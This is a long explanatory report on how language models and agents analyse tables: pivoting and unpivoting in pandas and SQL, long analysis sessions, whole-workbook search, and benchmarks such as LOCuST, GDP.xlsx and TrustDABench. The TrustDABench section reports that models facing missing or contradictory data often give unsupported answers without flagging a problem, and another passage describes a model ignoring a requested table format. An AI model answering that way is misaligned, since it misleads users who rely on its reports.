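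In one of their examples, QwQ's single program used the wrong statistical threshold, ran without an error message and gave a wrong answer. In the loop, the model's first program crashed because it used the numpy library without importing it. The model read the error message, fixed the program and got the right answer. A loop is good at catching errors that produce a message like this, but the model would notice a wrong threshold only by checking its own reasoning.

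Tian and colleagues built an agent on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agent breaks a question into parts, fetches the data for each and calls tools to calculate. It averaged 40.2% on the hardest groups of questions, compared with 9.4% for a single query and 7.7% for putting the records in the prompt.

They then removed one part at a time and tested the agent on questions that combine all four kinds of record. The full agent scored 52.8%. It scored 43.7% without the calculating tools and 38.8% without the step that breaks the question into parts. Planning what to fetch helped more than exact arithmetic, even for a model of this size.

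### Following the right plan

If planning matters so much, the right plan should help a model a lot. Wang, Ren and colleagues wrote a plan for every SciTaRC question, using five kinds of instruction: select values, compute, repeat for each item, branch on a condition, and return the answer. The plans average about ten instructions, and the longest has 27. Four open models then answered the questions with no plan, with their own plan, and with the correct one.

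| Model | No plan | Own plan | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (writes code) | 21.3% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 41.5% | 36.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.7% | 34.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | 49.3% | 41.8% | 49.1% |

The correct plan added at most 6.2 points, and every model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is carrying out a long procedure, whether in prose or in code. The three models that reasoned in prose did worse with their own plans than with no plan, which the researchers attribute to the effort of following a rigid procedure.

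That conclusion holds for these four models, which are much weaker than the best ones tested. An instruction such as "select the accuracy scores" also requires the model to find those scores in raw LaTeX, so a model may fail to follow the plan because it misread the table. The code model again had only one attempt.

A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a different main problem. The researchers examined 98 wrong answers it gave in reasoning mode, working in prose, and recorded the first mistake that made each one wrong. In 73% of cases, the model had misunderstood the question or what the table's entries meant. Calculation errors made up 17%, wrong cells 7% and forgotten intermediate results 3%. An interpreter could have prevented the calculation errors but not the misunderstandings, because it would run a program based on a misunderstanding as written. The researchers didn't give this model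 the correct plans, so it isn't clear how many of its errors they would have fixed.

### Long sessions

The questions so far stand alone, but in practice a manager might tell an agent to leave out coffee from now on, then ask what one total would be with coffee included, then return to the version without it. The North's revenue is 350 with coffee and 270 without. The agent has to use the right figure for each request, and a program that uses the wrong one will still run without an error.

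*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns public data-analysis notebooks into 68 sessions with an average of 33 requests each. In one session about Netflix, the user asks for a ranking of promising markets and keeps changing the method. In request 18, the user tries a different cutoff for what counts as a long film, for that answer only. In request 24, the user asks for the current top markets with their scores from request 12, before a penalty was added. On average, a request depends on results from about 11 requests earlier.

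The agents worked in Python, in one environment that kept all their variables, and could take up to 40 steps per request. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 48.5% of requests right, followed by GPT-5.4 at 43.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 41.6%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first tenth of a session and the last. Later requests combine more earlier results, so some of the drop comes from harder questions.

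Mistakes specific to long sessions made up 52% to 69% of the errors, depending on the model. The most common kind was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from earlier. Agents also chose the wrong version of a definition or failed to restore an old one. Forgetting what the user had said was less common.

Taking more steps didn't reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 170 steps per session and GPT-5.4 only 69, yet GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher. All the agents took fewer steps per request as sessions went on, and Xu and colleagues suggest the agents relied on what they had already built and checked it less. On a sample of the sessions, Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, scored 4.4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the standard setup.

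The researchers also cleared the Python environment once partway through a session, so that the agent had to rebuild its results from the conversation. Sessions that had been going badly improved slightly, probably because the reset removed wrong values, but sessions that had been going well got much worse. A user would therefore have to know whether the earlier answers were right before deciding to reset.

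## Pivoting and unpivoting a table

A model can leave the arithmetic to code, but it still has to make the decisions, and one line of pivot code involves several. The program that produces the manager's slide requires five decisions.

| Choice | On the manager's slide |
|---|---|
| The row keys, whose values label the rows | Region |
| The header column, whose values become column headers | Quarter |
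| The value column, which supplies the numbers | Revenue |
| The aggregation function, which combines rows that share a cell | Sum |
| What to put in a cell that no row falls into | Doesn't arise here |

If r is a combination of row keys, c is a value of the header column and f is the aggregation function, then each cell of the result is:

cell(r, c) = f(values of all rows with keys r and header value c)

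For r = North and c = Q1, the values are 120 and 80, and their sum is 200. Repeated values have to stay in the list, so two sales of 80 count twice. If the list is empty, the average is undefined. SQL returns null (an empty value) even for a sum, although in arithmetic the sum of no numbers is zero.

Unpivoting requires fewer choices. *PiLLar* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) represents it as Φ = (A_unpivot, A_var, A_value), which are the columns to collapse, the name of the new column for their headers, and the name of the new column for their values. For the slide, these would be {Q1, Q2}, Quarter and Revenue.

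*TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, excludes tables with repeated keys from its layout changes because unpivoting can't separate rows that a pivot has combined.

Pivots are harder partly because the column headers come from the data, so a single row with "q2" instead of "Q2" would create an extra column.

The request also often leaves out the aggregation function. "Revenue by region and quarter" calls for a sum, but "price by region and quarter" could mean a plain average or total revenue divided by total units.

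Finally, a pivoted table is correct only if every cell is right. If a model answers directly and gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get a whole grid of ten regions by twelve months right only 30% of the time. With code, the cells tend to be right or wrong together, because one mistake in the code affects most of them.

### The slide in pandas

The obvious way to produce the slide in pandas is:

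`sales.pivot(index="Region", columns="Quarter", values="Revenue")`

Since `pivot` can't combine rows, this stops with the message "Index contains duplicate entries, cannot reshape". A small change makes it run:

`sales.pivot_table(index="Region", columns="Quarter", values="Revenue")`

But `pivot_table` takes the average unless the program asks for something else, so the slide comes out wrong. Adding `aggfunc="sum"` gives the correct numbers.

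| Region | Q1, default | Q2, default | Q1, sum | Q2, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| South | 75 | 90 | 150 | 180 |

The default version looks plausible but supports the wrong conclusions. It shows the North's revenue rising 50% from Q1 to Q2, when it actually fell 25%. It also puts the North ahead in Q2, when the South was ahead. One cell, the North's Q2, is correct because only one row falls into it, so a manager who checked only that number would find nothing wrong.

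If the manager also wants the products on the slide, Product becomes a row key and one cell has no data.

| Region | Product | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Coffee | 80 | (empty) |
| North | Tea | 120 | 150 |
| South | Coffee | 60 | 70 |
| South | Tea | 90 | 110 |

pandas marks the empty cell NaN, for "not a number". Programmers often add `fill_value=0` to tidy this up, and that choice changes later calculations. The average Q2 coffee revenue per region is 70 if the gap stays empty and 35 if it becomes zero.

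### The slide in SQL

In SQL, a pivot that works in nearly every database uses one expression for each new column:

`SELECT Region, SUM(CASE WHEN Quarter = 'Q1' THEN Revenue END) AS Q1, SUM(CASE WHEN Quarter = 'Q2' THEN Revenue END) AS Q2 FROM sales GROUP BY Region`

Each `CASE` returns the revenue for rows from its own quarter and null for other rows, and `SUM` ignores the nulls. The model has to write out the quarters itself, so it needs to have seen them. Once Q3 sales are added, this query will leave them out without raising an error. People often write `ELSE 0` before `END`, which has the same effect as `fill_value=0` in pandas.

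Some databases have a special command for pivots. In DuckDB, a free database engine, the slide takes one short line:

`PIVOT sales ON Quarter USING SUM(Revenue) GROUP BY Region`

DuckDB looks up the quarters itself. If the model omits `GROUP BY Region`, the query still runs, but DuckDB treats every column the query doesn't mention as a row key, in this case Region, Product and Units.

| Region | Product | Units | Q1 | Q2 |
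|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Tea | 10 | 120 | (empty) |
| North | Tea | 12 | (empty) | 150 |
| North | Coffee | 5 | 80 | (empty) |
| South | Tea | 10 | 90 | 110 |
| South | Coffee | 4 | 60 | (empty) |
| South | Coffee | 5 | (empty) | 70 |

Tea in the South gets a single row only because it sold 10 units in both quarters.

The command also differs between databases. SQL Server uses another word order and requires a list of the quarters, while SQLite has no `PIVOT`. A model that has learned from code for many databases can easily mix up their versions of the command.

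### Pivots over official statistics

National statistics offices publish many of their tables in pivoted form, so these tables make a good test. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOCuST, a benchmark of 2,559 questions in English and Dutch built from 2,241 tables published by Statistics Netherlands. A program generated the queries, GPT-4.1 suggested wording for the questions, and four experts from the statistics office checked or rewrote each one.

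Most of the difficulty is in grounding, which here means matching the words in a question to the codes in the tables. A separate collection of labels and definitions explains the codes. One question asks for the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. To answer it, the model has to match "small" to the code A041906, which stands for fewer than 101 pupils, and find four more codes for the school type, the religion and the two years.

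Lageweg and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Sol, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.8-27B. Their main score, observation F1, compares the columns and codes in the model's query with those in the reference query. If the reference query is for the North's Q1 revenue and the model's query is for its Q2 revenue, two of the three elements match and the score is 0.67. The score doesn't measure the calculation, so a query that averaged revenue instead of adding it up would still get 1.

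These are the average scores of the four models on the English questions, when they had to work from tables that a search system had found:

| What the question asks for | Observation F1 |
|---|---|
| An average | 0.71 |
| A single value | 0.66 |
| A sum | 0.53 |
| A minimum | 0.53 |
| An aggregation over joined tables | 0.51 |
| A maximum | 0.44 |
| A proportion | 0.42 |
| Values from joined tables | 0.41 |

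The models scored higher on averages than on lookups here, but this is weak evidence of their ability to calculate, since the score measures only whether they selected the right data. The score for aggregations over joined tables also overstates their ability, because both tables contain the same measure and a query that uses only one of them still selects most of the expected codes. None of the models' answers to these questions was fully correct.

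The models scored 0.82 on joins when the researchers gave them the right tables, twice their score when they relied on the search. The search put every table a question needed among its top five results for only 65% of the English questions, so the models often lacked a table they needed. They struggled with proportions either way, scoring 0.63 with the right tables and 0.42 with the search.

Given the right tables, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.87 in English and 0.84 in Dutch, the highest of the four models. The most common mistakes involved filters. Depending on the model, 18–23% of the English queries and 27–35% of the Dutch ones lacked an expected filter, usually because the model had filtered on a wrong code instead. All four models chose wrong codes on the same 45 of 307 English questions, so some questions are hard to match to the right codes regardless of the model.

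Execution accuracy was much lower, at 0.12 or less. Many of the failures were wrong answers, but correct answers in an unexpected format also count as failures. For example, one question asks how much electricity went to the culture, sports and recreation sector in Amstelveen in 2010. GPT-6 Sol returned the right number but got no credit because the reference answer also has columns for the region, year and sector. Even under a more lenient version of the score, 17% to 53% of the questions in each run were marked wrong although the query selected the right data and returned the right numbers.

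The researchers then asked the same models to return their answers as pivoted tables, again giving them the right source tables. The counts below combine all four models and both languages.

| | Ordinary SQL | Pivoted SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that failed to run | 158 | 651 |
| Failures from invalid syntax | 10 | 323 |
| Failures from referring to something unavailable, such as a missing column | 148 | 328 |
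| Queries that ran and returned exactly the right numbers | 1,141 | 720 |

About half of the failures came from invalid `PIVOT` syntax. Failed queries rose by 493, and queries that returned exactly the right numbers fell by 421, so the failures could account for nearly all of the loss.

The models selected almost the same data as before. Observation F1 changed by at most 0.04 when Lageweg and colleagues scored the text of every query, including those that didn't run. The score fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when they counted failed queries as zero, with the largest drop for Llama.

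One score, GPT-6 Sol's lenient execution accuracy on the English questions, rose from 0.10 to 0.38, although the model's queries hadn't improved. Pivoting moves labels such as the region into the column headers, which are not scored, so the model no longer lost points for omitting them.

These results measure a model's first attempt at writing a pivot. Each model saw two worked examples and wrote one query without running it. Invalid syntax produces an error message, so an agent that can run its queries would probably fix many of the 651 failures. The repaired queries would still have the same problems with codes and filters as ordinary queries.

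### Deciding which columns to unpivot

Unpivoting needs no aggregation function, but someone has to notice that a table needs it and pick the columns. In *Auto-Tables* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a small neural network to do both. They had no collection of messy tables with known solutions, so they took 15,000 tables already in database form and made them messy with the inverse operation. If pivoting a good table produces a messy one, unpivoting is the known solution for the messy one. This gave them 1.4 million training examples.

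The system has to choose among eight options, including leaving the table unchanged, and set the parameters. For an unpivot alone, the researchers count 2,500 combinations of first and last column in a 50-column table.

On 244 real cases from spreadsheets, websites, user forums and data scientists' notebooks, its first suggestion was right 57% of the time, and one of its top three was right 75% of the time. GPT-3.5, with one worked example of each operation in its prompt, got 19.6% right.

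The published breakdown of the system's choices covers 218 tables that needed a single step. The system chose the right operation for 147, a wrong one for 28, and none for the other 43, so its most common mistake was leaving a table unchanged when it needed a change. When it correctly chose to unpivot, it picked the right first column 89% of the time and the right last column every time. It also correctly identified all eight tables that needed a pivot, though these only required rearranging repeated rows, with nothing to add up.

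General-purpose models have caught up. When Xing and colleagues included these tables in MMTU, GPT-5 scored 71% and GPT-5-Chat 50%, with no special training. These scores are only roughly comparable with the 2023 results because the prompts and the exact set of questions differ.

You can't always tell from a single table whether it needs reshaping. In *Auto-Prep*, Lai, He and Chaudhuri (2025) studied 1,837 projects made with Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard software. They found that 43% needed some transformation and 89% contained more than one table.

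One example is a table of birth rates with a column for each year from 2010 to 2012. It isn't clear from this table alone that the years should move into a column of their own. But the same project has a calendar table whose Year column contains 2010, 2011 and 2012, and the two tables can be joined only after the birth rate table is unpivoted.

Their system combines both kinds of evidence by multiplying probabilities. The same project has a table with a column for each country. Based on that table alone, the system gives a probability of 0.6 to leaving it as it is and 0.4 to swapping its rows and columns. But swapping raises the probability that the joins between tables are right from 0.5 to 0.9. With 0.8 for each of the three other tables, swapping scores 0.8³ × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18 and leaving the table alone scores 0.8³ × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the system swaps. Across the real projects, it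 predicted over 70% of the preparation steps correctly, more than GPT-4 did.

Gao and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which several sets of columns could plausibly be unpivoted. One of their tables has four columns for each football match: home shots, away shots, home shots on target and away shots on target. A second table has one row per match and shot count, and the task is to reshape the first table into the same form. The right choice is to unpivot only the home shots and away shots columns.

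The language models tested picked all four columns, which is a sensible answer if you look only at the headers. But the new column then mixes two measures. If a team had ten shots, four of them on target, adding up that column would give 14.

The PiLLar system has a language model propose a set of columns, unpivots them, measures how well the result fits the second table, and prompts the model to revise its choice. It correctly matched an average of 87.9% of the columns across four datasets, compared with 76.1% for a single attempt. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

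On a set of ratings of US presidents, PiLLar reached only 60%. The model had to choose the right five of ten similar columns, from 252 possible combinations. When the researchers left out the columns involved in the unpivot, PiLLar matched everything correctly in all four datasets, so its errors all came from choosing those columns.

Models also reshape tables without being asked. In one case from *AIDABench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, the prompt asked for a table with exactly three columns: a child's ID, the name of an indicator and the result. The model instead returned a pivoted table with one column per indicator and many empty cells.

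Still, models handle reshaping better than some other table tasks. In *CITBench* (2026), they averaged 70.1 on transforming tables, 57.0 on cleaning them and 36.0 on matching records between them. They did worst on wide tables.

### The same data in different layouts

Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (*Same Data, Different Schemas*, 2026) tested whether a database's layout affects models' answers. They put one set of invented data into ten equivalent database designs, asked models the same 15 questions about each, and checked how often the answers from two designs agreed. They did this for a social media company and again for a shop.

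| Model family | Social media | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the shop questions were less ambiguous and the researchers used newer models for them, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, since two designs can give the same wrong answer, but when their answers differ, at least one is wrong.

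The designs differ in how they divide the data among tables. The study doesn't compare wide tables with long ones, so it is only indirect evidence about pivots, but some of the mistakes are the same. One question asked how many clips users had made from each live stream. In one design, clips have their own table, which lists only streams with at least one clip, and Claude's query left out every stream with none. In another design, its query listed those streams with a count of zero. A pivot raises the same issue when a combination has no rows, such as coffee in the North in Q2.

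In another case, Gemini had to find the people who had hosted the most live streams. One design keeps live streams in the same table as other live content, which has no host. Gemini's query grouped all the rows without a host and ranked that group first, with 2,000 streams.

Describing to the models the entities behind the tables, and how the designer had stored them, reduced disagreement on the shop questions to about 10%. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) instead proposes restructuring the database so that models make fewer mistakes.

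### What running the code can repair

A model can fail to reshape a table correctly because it writes invalid code, overlooks that the table needs reshaping, or chooses the wrong parameters. An agent that runs its code and reads the result can fix some of these mistakes much more easily than others.

Invalid code, like the 323 invalid `PIVOT` queries in LOCuST, is the easiest to fix because the error message usually points to the faulty part.

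A model that overlooks the need to reshape a table may or may not get an error. Suppose someone loads the manager's slide into a database and asks an agent for Q1 revenue. A query with the condition `Quarter = 'Q1'` fails because the slide has no Quarter column, and the agent can see from the list of columns that the quarters are in the headers.

The problem is harder to notice in Lai and colleagues' country table. The first column has the header Code, but the country codes (POL, CHL and so on) are the headers of the other columns. Joining this table to another on Code therefore returns no rows, without raising an error. An agent that reads the empty result would probably notice, but the mistake would go undetected in a program that passes the result straight on.

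An unrequested pivot, like the one in AIDABench, produces no warning, so the agent has to compare the result with the request to catch it.

Wrong parameters cause an error only when the operation can't run, for example because a column doesn't exist or `pivot` in pandas encounters duplicate rows. Even then, the easiest fix can replace the error with a wrong slide. An agent that reads "duplicate entries" might switch to `pivot_table` and get averages, or keep only the first row for each region and quarter, which gives 120 and 150 for the North and 90 and 110 for the South.

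Checking the total catches both mistakes. The revenue column of the sales table and the four cells of the correct slide both add up to 680. The averages add up to 415, and the slide without the duplicates adds up to 470. This check works only for sums, and it doesn't distinguish an empty cell from a zero.

It also wouldn't catch the football mistake, because the unpivoted column still has the same total as the four original columns combined. PiLLar often corrected that kind of mistake because it had a second table to compare the result with, but a manager who asks for a slide usually has no finished version to check against.

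## Where strong agents fail in real workbooks

In the 2026 tests, strong agents went wrong more often because they hadn't found all the data than because they miscalculated. An agent that runs its code can let the computer do the arithmetic and can repair a pivot that stops with an error.

### Calculation questions fell first

Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* (November 2026) follows 71 models released over two years. Plotly sells data-analysis software and wrote the 43 test questions itself. No model passed 39 of them until July 2026. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had answered every question correctly.

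The table shows how many questions of each kind OpenAI's models passed.

| Kind of question | GPT-4o, November 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics | 13 of 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ambiguous questions | 2 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Impossible requests | 4 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Data quality | 1 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
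| Statistics traps | 0 of 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Hidden needles | 0 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Ordinary analytics questions were nearly solved by August 2025. The "hidden needles" questions, which, judging by the name, require finding something buried in the data, stayed difficult the longest. There were only five such questions, so the broad order is more reliable than the exact scores.

Agents also do well on an older spreadsheet test. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, collects 912 requests from Excel forums, such as extracting part of a text string from every cell in a column. Another vendor, GPT for Work, tested its agent on a checked subset of them and reported the results in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. The company accepted 11 of its agent's failures as real mistakes, and on 7 of those the agent succeeded in more than half of the re-runs.

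These high scores may partly reflect how people write test questions. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) reviews benchmarks and 58 systems for analyzing tables. The benchmark questions routinely name columns, files and values that a newcomer to the data couldn't know, and 41 of the systems have no way to search for tables. If a question names the Revenue column and the value "North", the agent only has to do the calculation.

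### A colleague's question about a whole workbook

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark from the data-labeling company Surge AI, requires the agent to find the relevant data itself. Professionals in 13 fields wrote its 70 requests about 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files, which together hold 2.18 million filled cells. The requests are short, and 58 of the 70 never use the word "tab" or "sheet". The agent has up to an hour to work on the file with Python and the office suite LibreOffice, and answers in text.

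Each task has about 11 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The researchers ran 20 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, five times per task. Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%, and the median score was 19.3%. The leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 22.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 22.0%, though both got full marks on Plotly's exam.

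Several features of the test make these scores hard to compare with everyday use:

- The authors of the tasks each started from work at which AI models had already failed them, so the scores don't show how often agents fail at ordinary requests.
- All-or-nothing grading turns small gaps into failures. An agent that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would meet all 11 only 40% of the time.
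- A model judges the answers. It can open the file and run code to check them, but one wrong verdict on one criterion can turn a pass into a failure.
- Attempts that run out of time don't count at all, which may flatter slow agents.

Garre and colleagues then analyzed four failed attempts.

The first request was for a table of tenancies whose discounts were ending or that had a break clause someone could still use. Muse Spark 1.3 correctly listed the six tenancies with discounts ending. Three more qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. These three were on a separate tab called BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of them.

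The second was for the codes that a medical survey uses for patients who are housebound or have arthritis. GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes, with the right values, although all eight were in the same file. It also didn't mention that the survey's first form has no arthritis field.

The third was a plain lookup of an electrical cabinet's location and number. Gemini 3.8 Flash named a cabinet from a list of auxiliary power signals, but the correct cabinet's label appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet.

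In the fourth, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet. Each had a certification pending, which was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it. The agent reported that the workbook didn't identify who was handling the certifications. Another tab did, and it showed that only one product was cleared.

None of these agents made an arithmetic mistake. But the researchers picked these four attempts out of thousands, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is.

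### Why a complete set is harder than one cell

An agent can stop a lookup once it finds the right cell, but when a task requires every tenancy in a workbook, it also has to know whether it has missed any, which it can't tell from the six it has found.

Precision and recall separate these problems. *Precision* is the share of the returned items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct items that the agent returned. The tenancy answer had a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%. For the housebound codes, recall was 38%. The criteria for 39 of the 70 tasks require every correct item and no others.

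Longer lists give an agent more chances to miss items, but one oversight can cause several misses. The three missing tenancies were all on one tab, and reading that tab properly would probably have recovered them.

A calculation can only use the rows that the agent has found. In the sales table, coffee in the North has no Q2 row. Suppose that row is on another tab, called Late entries, with a revenue of 90. The North's total is then 440, but the SQL query for the North still returns 350, the correct sum of its three rows in the sales table. Rerunning the query wouldn't reveal the error. Checking the manager's slide against the sales table wouldn't either, because the slide and the table lack the same row. The agent has to look at the other tab to find it.

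Garre and colleagues point out that an agent can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook with a few lines of Python. Agents often skip this step and load the workbook into pandas, which keeps the values but drops the formatting, comments and drawings. In 21 of the 70 tasks, the answer depends on layout or on features like these, such as a strikethrough that marks a record as needing different treatment. Loading the data this way makes the arithmetic easy, but the agent may lose information it needs to decide which data to include.

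### Missing and contradictory evidence

Sometimes the file doesn't contain the answer. *TrustDABench* tests whether agents notice when this happens. It takes questions from two data-analysis benchmarks and alters the files behind them, producing 2,340 tasks that human experts checked. Eight models attempted these tasks using Python and command-line tools.

In about half of the tasks, the alteration makes the question unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary column, blanking out values, or entering two different values for the same fact. A response scores 1 if it declines or asks for clarification and says what is wrong, 0.5 if it notices the problem but still gives an answer, and 0 otherwise.

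GPT-5.5 scored highest, averaging 24.21%, followed by Qwen3.7-Max at 14.92%. The eight models averaged 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when it was contradictory.

One question was about the average performance score of contract staff. The researchers had renamed another column so that the file had two Total Score columns, which gave different averages. GPT-5.5 noticed both, then chose between them based on a name that the file-reading software had generated. If the sales table had two Revenue columns, for instance, pandas would rename the second one Revenue.1, which makes it look like a spare copy even though the name doesn't indicate which column is right.

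*TrustDABench* attributes such failures to models' tendency to keep computing once they have a working program, without checking that the data supports the result. On one of the two source benchmarks, in about three quarters of the cases where the model should have refused but didn't, it gave an unsupported answer without mentioning a problem.

Telling the models what might be wrong raised their scores, especially for the stronger models, but the scores stayed low. DeepSeek-V3 declined to answer most of the TabularMath problems with missing values, but those tables were small and the prompt included a warning. Since GPT-5, OpenAI's models have also passed all five of Plotly's tests with impossible requests. Those requests may be easier to recognize as impossible than a question that became unanswerable when someone changed one column.

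### The same data in a new layout

The remaining alterations change only how the data appears, not the correct answer. The failure rates cover only tasks that the model had solved in their original form. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 9.10%. GPT-5.5, the best at refusing, failed 13.23%, and the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 36.99%.

The change that hurt every model most was adding rows that aren't real observations, such as totals, samples or test entries, each labeled as such. In the sales table, counting a row labeled Total with a revenue of 680 would double the sum of the Revenue column to 1,360. This is an error of precision, whereas the tenancy answer had a problem with recall.

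For seven of the eight models, the second most damaging change was rearranging data across a workbook's sheets, for example by giving each year its own sheet. An agent that reads only the first sheet then computes a correct total for one year but omits the others.

Switching a CSV file between wide and long form did less damage. *TrustDABench* groups it with the rearranged sheets and two other structural changes, and the four together did slightly less harm than rewriting values in another format or unit. Since the rearranged sheets were so damaging, the other three changes must have been fairly mild. Strong agents can evidently cope with a pivoted table if they know it contains all the data.

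Some of the 9.10% is probably due to chance, since an agent can fail a task on a second try with nothing changed. But chance doesn't explain all of it, because the most severe group of changes, which includes the extra rows, did 2.8 times as much damage as the simplest group, which includes shuffling rows.

### Building and repairing workbooks

Finding the right cells also matters when the agent has to change a workbook. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) contains 321 tasks that financial experts built from company reports and other business data. The average workbook has 11.8 sheets, and the average task changes 593.5 cells. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 34.89%, in tests from March 2026, though newer models may do better.

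In financial modeling, the agent must finish a partly built model spread over about 15 sheets. Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.69% of the target cells right on average, but completed only 34% of the tasks. A task counts as complete only if every cell in the workbook is right, including those the agent should have left alone. Financial models need about 1,160 changes on average, so if the errors had been spread evenly, Opus would have completed almost none of the tasks. In the tasks it failed, it got at least 84% of the target cells right on average.

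Debugging was harder. The agent receives a workbook with planted errors, such as double counting or a wrong reference, and no hint of where they are. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 12% of these workbooks completely.

The researchers used another AI tool, Claude Code, to classify why Claude Opus 4.6 failed. Most often, it hadn't inspected the workbook enough or had picked the wrong cells to change. In one banking model, it correctly defined book value per share as total equity divided by shares outstanding, but its formulas pointed to the wrong rows, and it got only 4.1% of the target cells right.

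### How much of the difficulty is still calculation

The GDP.xlsx scores allow a rough estimate of how many of the strongest agents' failures come from finding data and how many from computing with it, though no test separates the two cleanly. Garre and colleagues labeled what each of the 70 tasks requires, and most tasks have several labels.

| What the task requires | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Applying rules and conditions | 50 |
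| Linking data across sheets | 41 |
| Calculating in several dependent steps | 29 |
| Choosing the authoritative source | 24 |
| Reading layout and formatting | 21 |
| Noticing a wrong premise or a gap in the file | 14 |
| Following a set output format | 15 |
| Cleaning up duplicates and typos | 8 |

The other 41 tasks, or 58.6% of the total, don't need a multi-step calculation. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of all attempts. Even if all of those passes came from these 41 tasks, its failures on them would still make up 20.3% of all attempts, or a third of its failures. For a model with the median score of 19.3%, the same reasoning gives about half.

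These shares are minimums, and they would be higher if the agents passed some of the 29 calculation tasks, as they presumably did. Those tasks usually require finding data too, so a failure on one may not be a calculation error. The shares might not hold for a random sample of office work, because the professionals chose work that models had found hard.

In other tests of models that use code, choosing the data was also a large part of the problem. In LOCuST, models often filtered on the wrong codes even when they had the right tables. In LongDS-Bench, the most common mistake was applying a correct step to the wrong earlier result.

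Strong agents still make calculation errors, though. On *AIDABench*, a set of 603 data-analysis tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 59.43 out of 100 on one try and 70.78 when the best of three tries counted. *AIDABench* attributes 67.1% of the model's wrong answers to questions to numerical calculation, which amounts to roughly a fifth of all the questions. The model was running Python, so many of these errors probably came from using the wrong formula or rows rather than from arithmetic. When it had to produce a file instead of an answer, 84.8% of its failures came from misunderstanding the request.

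GRID's *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* points out that OpenPyXL, the Python library that models often use for Excel files, can't run formulas. An agent using it therefore has to rewrite the calculation in Python, and its version may not match the original. GRID has an interest in this argument because it sells a spreadsheet engine, but OpenPyXL does have this limitation.

Agents also do significantly worse as financial tasks get harder, according to *MBABench* (2026), which has them build whole finance spreadsheets from general instructions. In Plotly's exam, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed one of the five statistics traps in July 2026, seven months after GPT-5.2 had passed every ordinary analytics question.

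## Testing whether a system can be trusted with analysis

People choosing a system for analysis often see only one accuracy score, which can hide a gap between how well the system looks up values and how well it calculates with them. Suppose a system gets 97% of lookups and 60% of calculations right. On a test where 80% of the questions are lookups and the rest are calculations, it scores 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 60 = 89.6%. In an office where 80% of the questions are calculations and the rest are lookups, its accuracy would be only 0.2 × 97 + 0.8 × 60 = 67.4%.

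The test can also rank the wrong system first. A competitor that got 90% of lookups and 80% of calculations right would score 88% on the test and come second, but in the office it would be right 82% of the time, more often than the winner.

### The mix of questions

The share of lookups varies widely between benchmarks. In WikiSQL, 22,707 of the 80,654 queries use an aggregate function, according to *OmniSQL* (2025), so about 72% only select and filter. For WikiTableQuestions, Pasupat and Liang (2015) classified 200 questions by the operations they need in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*. Only 13.5% were plain lookups, and another 5.5% needed a lookup and a step to the next row. The largest group, 24.5%, asked for something with the highest or lowest value.

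If everything beyond a plain lookup counts as calculation, a system that answers 97% of lookups and 60% of calculations correctly would score about 87% on the mix of questions in WikiSQL and 65% on the mix in WikiTableQuestions.

It is harder to say what people ask at work. *Towards Practical Differential Privacy for SQL Queries* (2017) reports that about a third of the queries in a real workload returned only aggregates, and that half of the aggregate functions were counts. The other two thirds weren't necessarily lookups, since queries often returned hundreds of thousands of rows.

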